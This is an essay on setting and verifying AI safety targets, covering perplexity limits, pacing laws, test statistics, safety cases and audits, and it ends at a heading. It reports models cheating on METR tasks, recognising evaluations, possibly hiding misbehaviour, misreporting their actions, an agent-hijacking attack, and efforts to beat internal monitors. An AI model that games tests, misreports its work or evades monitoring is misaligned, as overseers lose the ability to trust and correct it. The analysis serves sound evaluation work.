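Developers test the model on text it has not seen in training, so that it can't simply repeat what it has memorised. They test the base model, which is the result of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), before they train it to hold conversations or reason through problems.

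On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that included the company's internal figures. The third column converts these figures into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct token, assuming they use natural logarithms.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
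|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Later internal model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown new abilities |

The next window is about as far below 0.76 as GPT-4 was below GPT-3.5. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" in that window but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects that models will get better at recognising tests and that some current methods for checking their behaviour will work less well.

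Pachocki is particularly worried that AI will start finding better pretraining methods. OpenAI had given its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when the model at 0.76 suddenly began solving them one after another. He thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as early as 2027, too fast for progress in monitoring to keep up.

He wants developers to agree on a first limit, measured by perplexity and other tests, and on what they must achieve before anyone exceeds it. One possible condition is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A developer can measure perplexity throughout a training run, so it could stop before crossing such a limit, whereas many tests of dangerous abilities only work well on a finished model.

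### The post of 30 November

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted the idea as company policy, according to Anews. They wrote on OpenAI's website that there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and that these limits can change as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also wrote that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold.

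For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would make monitorability the main condition for proceeding, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. They also want rivals to share the burden of caution. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September without knowing whether others followed comparable standards.

A usable target would need numbers for both monitorability and perplexity. For example, developers might agree not to go below a log-perplexity of 0.70 until their monitors caught 99% of planted sabotage attempts and raised false alarms on no more than 1% of honest work. OpenAI has proposed nothing this specific. The window from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, and PYMNTS notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

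### Would a perplexity limit work?

Pachocki himself lists several of the main objections, including that developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data. Thezvi adds that they use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer treats "hospitalisation" as a single token and another splits it into three. If the first model gives the word a probability of one in eight and the second gives each piece one in two, both give the whole word the same probability. They predict it equally well, but the first has an average loss of 2.08 per token and the second 0.69.

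Dividing the total loss by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens partly solves this problem. Each model's loss for the fifteen-letter word is then 3 bits, or 0.2 bits per byte of text. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has suggested this measure for comparisons between companies. His team has already made one direct comparison, as thezvi reports. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same text with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the result for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

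Other companies can't easily repeat this, because OpenAI's test text comes from its own internal code. Outsiders can't check the published figures either. OpenAI couldn't just publish the text, because it might end up in other models' training data and inflate their scores. A model's success at predicting one company's code may also reveal little about its knowledge of other subjects, such as biology. Pachocki concedes that code was a poor test for OpenAI's oldest models and expects developers to find measures that transfer between companies. Until they do, thezvi would have each company publish its own models' scores over time, which would at least reveal sudden acceleration.

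A more serious problem is that much recent progress has not affected perplexity. Reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without improving the base model's predictions. thezvi observes that on OpenAI's own chart, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 did almost three years earlier, although it was much more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of the progress in between.

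Pachocki replies that pretraining creates the abilities and later methods such as reasoning bring them out. Reasoning models did depend on a skill that first appeared in GPT-4. But a regulator cares about what people can do with a model, whether its abilities come from pretraining or later work, so OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity alongside other evaluations is essential. A developer should have to stop if either perplexity or a direct test of dangerous abilities reaches its limit.

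Some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model, so the score has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30. Pachocki accepts that near the floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits could allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

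Critics also question what the figures mean. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers point out that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little test text. Thezvi doubts that perplexity caused the jump in mathematics, because the models were improving in many other ways at the same time. Pachocki himself says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

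This last point weakens the case for any particular limit. A developer can measure whether its model has reached 0.70, but nobody can yet explain why 0.70 is safer than 0.68. The limit is more useful as an agreed point at which all developers stop to test than as a boundary between safe and dangerous models.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to control the pace of AI progress. In September he called on governments and companies to slow progress enough for safety work to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing.

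The speed limit, the most specific of the proposals, would bar anyone from using a new frontier model to improve future models for 60 to 90 days, and regulators could extend the wait. Under the pacing rule, the authorities could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The proposed risk assessments would also cover training and use inside the company.

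A waiting period before each new model can help build the next one could be checked with a date and a record of what each model worked on, without measuring intelligence. With a wait of 90 days, AI could go through at most about four such generations a year, even if training took no time. But the rule doesn't limit how much better each generation is, and the previous model can keep working on research during the wait. The rule would therefore be more effective against a rapid chain of small improvements than against one large jump.

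Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, which would allow about 26 generations a year. Safety research is exempt, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to the plan. A trial with such a short wait can show whether the rule is workable, but it would hardly slow a company whose frontier models already appear months apart.

The company has also delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted this. The delay is a real sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it has only a modest effect on the pace of progress. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a company otherwise moving at twice its historical speed would still average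 about 1.8 times its historical speed over the year, and Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

### Who rejects pacing

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The White House may matter more than Congress here. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects Democrats to be more open to regulation when they take control of Congress in January, but Trump could still resist their bills.

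Trump mainly argues that strict rules would let China catch up. Amodei shares the concern and rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access to data centres, to protect the American lead and so give American companies time to be careful.

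He estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a company produced two generations a year and each 90-day wait delayed the next by the full 90 days, the waits would add up to six months, which could use up the whole lead within a year. The actual loss would be smaller because research continues during a wait. Even so, the plan depends heavily on export controls working or on China accepting similar limits.

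Some in the industry distrust the regulator more than the technology. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei has no plan to control the officials who could shut a model down, and that large companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Since Amodei's proposal targets frontier developers, its direct costs would fall mainly on large companies. They could still shape the rules, but a published formula such as the fivefold test would leave officials and companies less room for favouritism than a requirement for "sufficient" safeguards.

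Others think pacing doesn't go far enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Casar wants to outlaw any AI "too powerful for humans to control". To enforce such a ban, officials would need a test for whether a model is that powerful, preferably one they could apply before training ends.

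## What can tests show about whether a target is met?

A test of whether a model is too powerful, or safe enough, can only sample the model's behaviour, so readers have to infer the rest. What they can infer depends first on the number of trials. A few hundred trials can support a claim that a safeguard fails less than once in a hundred attempts, but no feasible number can support a claim of one failure in a billion. Several of the assumptions used to calculate how many trials are needed also don't hold for language models.

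### How many clean trials a target needs

A filter that lets through one dangerous request in twenty has a 95% chance of stopping the first request it sees and a 90% chance of stopping the first two. Its chance of stopping 59 in a row is just under 5%. So if a tester sends a filter 59 independent requests and it stops them all, she can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in twenty times. More generally, if *n* independent trials produce no failures:

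95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Limit on failures | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |
| 1 per billion flight hours | About 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

The first row is xAI's limit on answers to restricted queries, which anyone with access to the model could test in an afternoon. The last row is aviation's limit for a single catastrophic failure. A tester can still show that a filter meets the limit of 1 in 20 if it lets one request through, but this takes 93 trials instead of 59.

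Engineers don't try to prove by testing that software meets aviation's limit, because the tests would take impossibly long. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed this in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Even 10,000 computers running at once would need 34 years to complete 3 billion hours of testing. They also considered a common remedy, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote on each decision. This helps only if the versions fail independently, and nobody can establish that at such low failure rates without equally long tests. In an earlier experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict.

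In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini concluded that, without other evidence, a program that has run for a long time without failing has about an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. A developer whose model has been on sale for a year without a catastrophe could, on that evidence alone, be only about 50% confident of another such year. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that careful development and a good record with similar programs should raise confidence, but they found no combination of evidence strong enough to support claims at the level aviation requires.

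Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can run many of their trials cheaply. A developer can send a model 300,000 requests and have software grade the answers, which is enough to test a limit of 1 in 100,000 if the grading is accurate. But the trials closest to real harm are slow and need human participants. To show that fewer than 1 in 100 novices could complete a laboratory task with a model's help, researchers would have to recruit 299 novices and find that none of them could complete it.

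### Two successes in ten

Tests of dangerous abilities often produce a few successes, and the tester then needs a range for the true success rate. The standard exact method is the Clopper-Pearson interval. For two successes in ten trials, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 56%. If the true rate were at the lower end, a model would succeed two or more times in only 2.5% of such tests. If it were at the upper end, the model would succeed two or fewer times in only 2.5% of them.

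OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got this result on the simulated company network described earlier, taking it over completely in two of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten, which gives a range from 26% to 88% that overlaps widely with GPT-5.5's. If the models were equally good, eight successes in twenty attempts would be split at least this unevenly about 17% of the time, so the results are only weak evidence that Mythos Preview was the better attacker. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that Britain's AI Security Institute first reported three successes in ten for Mythos Preview and later six in ten, a difference that chance could easily explain.

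Results of zero are just as uncertain. The paper lists the success rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as below 5%, but these figures are based on only 15 and 10 attempts, respectively, all of which failed. At 95% confidence, those failures rule out only rates above 18% and 26%. Both models stopped, on average, halfway through the attack or earlier, so their true rates may well have been below 5%, but showing this would have taken 59 attempts per model without a success.

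### The trigger rule of the cyber floor

The paper's proposed cyber floor uses the same kind of interval. It requires a developer to add safeguards if the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval for complete attacks is above zero. This rule is meant to keep the outcome from depending on "a single noisy draw".

A model with a true success rate of zero never succeeds, so a single success always puts the lower end of the confidence interval above zero. One success in ten trials gives a lower end of 0.25%, and one in a thousand gives 0.0025%. A rule that triggers when the lower end is above zero therefore triggers after any success, and whether a model triggers it depends heavily on how many trials the developer runs.

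| True success rate | Triggers the floor in 10 trials | In 59 trials | In 299 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A developer whose model succeeds 5% of the time would avoid the floor in six out of ten tests if each test had ten trials, but in only one out of twenty if each had 59. The paper requires developers to fix the number of trials beforehand, so they can't stop as soon as the results favor them, but they can still choose a small number.

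A common standard could solve this by setting a minimum number of trials, large enough to detect the lowest success rate that worries the regulator. It would be better to reverse the burden of proof and require developers to add safeguards unless they could show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below 5%. A company that ran only ten trials could never show this, so it would have a reason to run more. Running 59 trials of 100 million tokens each would cost a modest $59,000, at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens.

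### Does the test resemble real use?

All these calculations concern reliability, which is whether a measurement gives consistent results. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes this from validity, which is whether a measurement accurately reflects what it stands for. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too light is reliable but not valid, and weighing yourself repeatedly won't reveal the error.

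In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how models behave in practice, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model that refuses a dangerous question at the start of a conversation may answer it later, after the user has gradually changed the context. If all 59 requests in a refusal test are opening questions, the result is weak evidence of how the model will respond to the twentieth message in a conversation.

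The simulated company network is more realistic, but every attempt uses the same initial route into it. This makes the results comparable, but real attackers can choose among routes. Scores can also depend on which of a test's tasks are used. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites a best score of about 20% on the full set of 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, a test of exploiting known software flaws, and a score of 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset that OpenAI ran with its own software. The tasks, the software and probably the generation of models all differ, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the gap.

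Testing models one at a time can also miss some risks. Kasirzadeh points out that several models acting together, or one model embedded in a larger system, might cause a catastrophe even if each model is harmless on its own.

### When a clean result means little

A model may fail a test of dangerous ability only because the testers didn't try hard enough. Collman and colleagues complain that developers treat a failed attempt as proof that an ability is absent. They illustrate this by inserting the missing qualification into companies' sentences. Google DeepMind's safeguards, for example, then apply to models that "we assess to" pose severe risks. They found that none of the five frameworks they reviewed, all since replaced or revised, adequately allowed for false negatives, which are tests that miss a danger.

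The size of that allowance depends on how common a dangerous ability is among models and how often the test misses it, and developers rarely give either number. If 30 out of 100 models have the ability and the test misses it in one out of five of those, six dangerous models will pass along with the 70 harmless ones. A model that passes then has an 8% chance of being dangerous, and a company that wants that chance below 1% needs a much better test.

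A model can also appear to meet a target because testers gave it too little computing power. On the simulated network, scores were still rising at 100 million tokens. Developers could test at several token limits and publish the score at each, which would let a regulator estimate the result for an attacker with more money.

The trials may also not be independent. A tester might write six dangerous requests and word each in ten ways, making sixty prompts. If the model refuses one wording of a request, it will probably refuse the other nine. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of wordings per request and *r* is the correlation between their results. If the correlation is 0.5, the sixty prompts provide about as much information as eleven independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 24% instead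 of 5%.

Correlation still matters after release because every copy of a model has the same flaws from the first day, whereas pumps of the same type wear out at different times. One model's failures may therefore be spread out over time while another's all occur in the same week, even if the two models have the same average failure rate.

Finally, a test may be too easy. A saturated test such as Cybench can show that a model has basic hacking skills, but not that it lacks advanced ones, so a developer can no longer use it to argue that a new model is safe.

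### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three results. METR usually gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR then calculates the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.

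GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted such attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
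|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If a regulator had set a limit of 50 hours, the model would have passed under the first rule, with the entire interval below 50, and failed by a wide margin under the third. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the results, but not for doubt about the rule that defines what counts as a result.

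Each rule has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Counting it as success credits a model with programming skill for exploiting a bug in the test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. The right choice also depends on the hazard. METR's standard rule makes sense for a limit on programming ability. But a cyber test should probably count it as a success when a model gets through a simulated network by an unexpected route, because a real attacker would do the same.

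METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the model's scores on other tests and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but OpenAI supplied the scores, and a trend is weak evidence of whether a particular model departs from it.

### Models that recognise a test

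METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and was often aware of its situation. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this.

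Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves, but if it does, test results can greatly understate how often the model breaks its instructions in real use. Suppose a model exceeds its instructions in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and never exceeds its instructions in those. Testers would then see violations in only about 0.2% of trials. If they saw two in 1,000 trials, they could report with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.7%, about a third of the true figure. Running 100,000 trials would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.2%.

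OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is sensible, and the tracking would help readers judge a clean result. For example, a developer could report that a model mentioned being in a test in 15% of trials and misbehaved three times as often in the rest. But the 15% would count only recognition that appears in the model's written reasoning.

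A fall in visible misbehaviour may therefore mean that a model behaves better or that it hides misbehaviour better. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies. METR says it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It adds that tests just before release can't establish which explanation is right, and that doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

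### When a measure becomes a goal

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once authorities use them to control policy. Safety targets are vulnerable to the same effect, now known as Goodhart's law, most obviously when a developer trains a model on the test. Training a model to refuse a known list of dangerous queries will improve its refusal rate on that list faster than it improves the model's safety.

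It can also happen without any intention to cheat. A company produces many versions of a model during training and wants to release one that meets the target. If ten versions all have a true failure rate of 1 in 20, each has about a 5% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure, and the chance that at least one does so is about 39%. The company will then release that version, although it is no safer than the others.

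A limit can also lead developers to work on whatever it doesn't measure. If the limit were based only on perplexity, developers close to it would have a strong reason to invest in step-by-step reasoning, which perplexity doesn't capture.

One defence is to keep the test tasks hidden from the people who train the model. Hidden tests still become less informative with use, because a developer learns a little from each score, even without seeing the tasks. The test's keepers should therefore limit the number of attempts and replace some tasks regularly. To keep results comparable over the years, they can give both the old and new versions to the same model.

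Another defence is pre-registration, which means publishing the rules before the test begins. The rules should cover the number of trials, the computing budget, the software, the treatment of cheating and when to stop. The stopping rule is easy to overlook. Suppose a tester plans 59 trials of a filter, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 93 trials because one failure in 93 would also meet the limit. Either plan alone would give a filter with a true failure rate of 1 in 20 a 5% chance of passing, but extending the test in this way raises that chance to 7.5%.

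Pre-registration determines which figure a developer must report, but that figure may still measure the wrong thing. METR already had a standard rule for handling cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still distrusted the result.

Developers can make some tests more realistic by using past incidents. In October 2026, OpenAI described testing its monitoring systems on both recorded and simulated incidents, according to Business Standard. However, there are few recorded incidents, and a monitor that catches them may miss new kinds.

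Despite these weaknesses, tests are still good at showing that a model is *not* safe enough. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was less honest with users about what it had done and continued with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI didn't need three million trials to decide this, because a few clear failures can show that a model misses a strict target, whereas it takes a vast number of successes to show that a model meets one.

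### Safety cases

When tests can't show that a system meets its target, engineers in other industries write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute suggest that developers use safety cases to determine whether a model meets the thresholds in their own frameworks.

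A safety case starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that a reviewer can examine. For a model that only employees use, the main claim might be that the model won't damage computers outside the company. This could be supported by the claims that a closed environment keeps the model off the internet and that, if the environment fails, a monitor stops the model before it does harm.

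Dividing the claim in this way can greatly reduce the amount of testing. If the environment and the monitor each pass 59 trials, the developer can claim that each fails less than once in 20 times. If they fail independently, both will fail less than once in 400 times. Testing the two as a single system to the same limit would take about 1,200 trials. But the developer has to establish independence in some other way, for example by showing that the monitor is a different model on separate machines. The confidence is also a little lower, because each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong.

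*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies the structure to the harder problem of showing that a capable AI agent is honest. Developers would train the agent through debates, and the case for its safety has four main claims: that the agent has become good at debating, that being good at debating means it is mostly honest, that it won't become much less honest after release, and that people use it only where a few errors are tolerable.

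A developer can test the first claim directly, but the second needs a theory of why honesty wins debates, and the paper lists open research problems that must be solved before the argument would convince anyone. The case holds only if all four claims are true. If a reviewer were 95% sure of each, and her doubts about them were unrelated, she should be only 81% sure of the whole case, far less than a limit of one in a million would require.

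A safety case therefore doesn't remove the need for a target. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide what is acceptable. Anthropic, which sketched several safety cases in 2024, thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible. It wants a clear, checkable argument that ideally establishes an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

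Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 required a company body to approve a safety case before the general release of a model that had reached one of its thresholds. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new and complex behaviour.

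The guidelines give an idea of what such documents would contain. According to The Indian Express, they advise developers to avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, to attack their own closed environments to find gaps, and to keep records that nobody can alter. They also say a live monitor should catch nearly all misbehaviour, alert someone on call and pause the run automatically. By the same statistics, a developer that wanted to claim its monitor catches 99% of incidents would have to plant about 300 test incidents and see the monitor catch every one.

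The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of models inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Thezvi doubted that the September proposals would be enough, but thought that fully carrying them out would put the industry "miles ahead of where we are today".

The main criticism of safety cases is that an argument can be persuasive without proving anything. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, after a safety case had found the type acceptably safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded that the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the design flaws behind the accident. But it had assumed from the start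 that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40% of the hazards open.

Leveson, who ran the experiment with 27 programs, later argued that safety cases invite this mistake. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe instead. AI developers are even more tempted to make this mistake than the Nimrod's engineers were, because a finding of "not safe enough" can delay a product worth billions of dollars.

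Collman and colleagues found an example in Anthropic's March 2025 policy. In it, the company promised a compelling case that it had overlooked no substantial threat, but the policy left out persuasive AI because too little was known about it. They argue that such a case most needs to address poorly understood dangers.

These criticisms apply more to badly made arguments than to the format, and a developer could guard against some of them. For each claim, the writers could state in advance what result would make them withdraw it. If they claim that a closed environment keeps a model off the internet, one successful connection during training should stop the run until they have rewritten the case. The developer could also pay a second team to write the case that the model is dangerous, with the same access to the evidence and no stake in the launch date.

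## How could outsiders verify a developer's claims?

A team that a developer pays to argue against its own model still works for the developer, and nobody outside the company can tell how hard the team looked for problems. Customers, rivals and officials who want to rely on a safety target need an outsider to check whether the developer has met it.

A developer may claim that it followed its own framework, that it measured a model correctly, or that its safeguards reduce the risk to a stated level. Each claim can be true while the others are false. A developer can run every test on schedule but make the tests too easy, or measure a danger correctly and then rely on a filter that misses half of the dangerous requests.

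| Claim | Evidence an auditor needs | Access required | What outsiders can check today |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer followed its framework | Dated test plans, results, release decisions and exceptions | Internal records and private interviews with staff | Whether promised reports exist, but rarely how the company made its decisions |
| The measurement is right | Test tasks, full transcripts, scoring rules and abandoned runs | The model with and without safeguards, and the testing software | A good deal, if the developer allows enough time |
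| Safeguards reduce the risk to the stated level | Error rates for each safeguard and proof that it covers all use | Live systems, customer traffic and security logs | Weaknesses in single safeguards, but not the total remaining risk |

### Did the company do what it promised?

An auditor can check compliance by listing every commitment in the framework, asking for the records for each one, and marking it as kept, broken or impossible to judge. An outsider with the schedule and the test logs could have discovered that Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late. Interviews help the auditor find what the records leave out, such as a warning that nobody wrote down.

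Vague commitments are harder to verify. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said the wording was "ambiguous" and that its safeguards against misalignment applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. The critics Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) and Steven Adler thought the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the question before release. An auditor would also have struggled to settle it unless OpenAI had written down its interpretation before testing the model.

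### Did it measure the model correctly?

An auditor can repeat a developer's tests or examine how the developer ran them. The Frontier Model Forum says outsiders can help confirm that a company's internal tests measure the intended abilities well. Full transcripts are especially useful because they show whether a model failed a task because it lacked the skill or because a tool broke. In 2025, METR reviewed the method of OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss, a model with published weights, and reported its recommendations and how OpenAI responded to them.

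### Do the safeguards work as well as claimed?

Suppose a developer limits a powerful hacking model to 50,000 vetted accounts. Over a year, 1,000 criminals apply under false identities and the identity check wrongly accepts 2% of them, which lets in 20. Thieves also take over 0.1% of the vetted accounts, which lets in another 50. If all 70 intruders misuse the model and the monitoring system misses 10% of them, seven go undetected. A developer that reported only its 2% false acceptance rate would leave out the stolen accounts, which let in most of the intruders.

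An auditor can measure false acceptance by sending in applicants with forged papers, without warning the staff who check them. She can measure a monitor's miss rate by planting examples of misuse. METR has done something close to this second test. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another non-profit, later did the same at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Such attacks show that someone can beat the monitor, but measuring its miss rate also requires a representative set of attempts.

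Account compromise is harder to measure, because customers report only the compromises they notice. A theft rate is of little use for model weights, because a single theft puts the model beyond all the other safeguards. An auditor can instead count the people and machines able to copy the weights, and hire skilled attackers to try to steal them. A year without a known theft is weak evidence of security, because skilled thieves can go undetected.

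An outside reviewer also has to check that each safeguard is running. Classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, can score well on accuracy tests but can't catch requests that never reach them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of one of its classifiers, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised a past risk rating for the worse.

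Outsiders have little data on any of these rates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calls for audited measurements of safeguard performance to replace its own guesses about how much restricted access reduces harm.

### Testing before release

Government testers get some of the best access to unreleased models. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute tested the biological safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI supplied internal policies, prototypes and model versions with some protections removed, and let the testers read the reasoning of its monitoring models. The institute met with OpenAI weekly and filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

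The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that no outside tester had continuous access to GPT-5 for more than three weeks before its release. The testers' technical access was limited to sending requests to the model, in some cases with its filters off or without its training to refuse. Such access is well suited to finding weaknesses, but it can't show how the company trained the model, how employees use it, or whether every customer's requests will pass through the filters.

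The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its experts first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. They then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Outside testers can find flaws that a developer misses, but these two findings don't establish how many flaws remain.

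*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often receive limited access, limited information and little time. The EU code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text.

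### Reviewing a risk report

A reviewer of a risk report examines the developer's argument and may do so without using the model. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report covered only the section on automated research and appeared more than two months after the report. Anthropic shared some unpublished material with METR. METR found, among other problems, that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

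METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key area of research. So the review confirmed the rating of "very low" risk but not the argument for it, and a reader who saw only the rating would not have known this. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version too.

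This kind of reviewer depends on the company to select the evidence. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, but had not done so for the August edition when it was published. METR later reviewed two sections of that edition anyway.

### Six days at OpenAI

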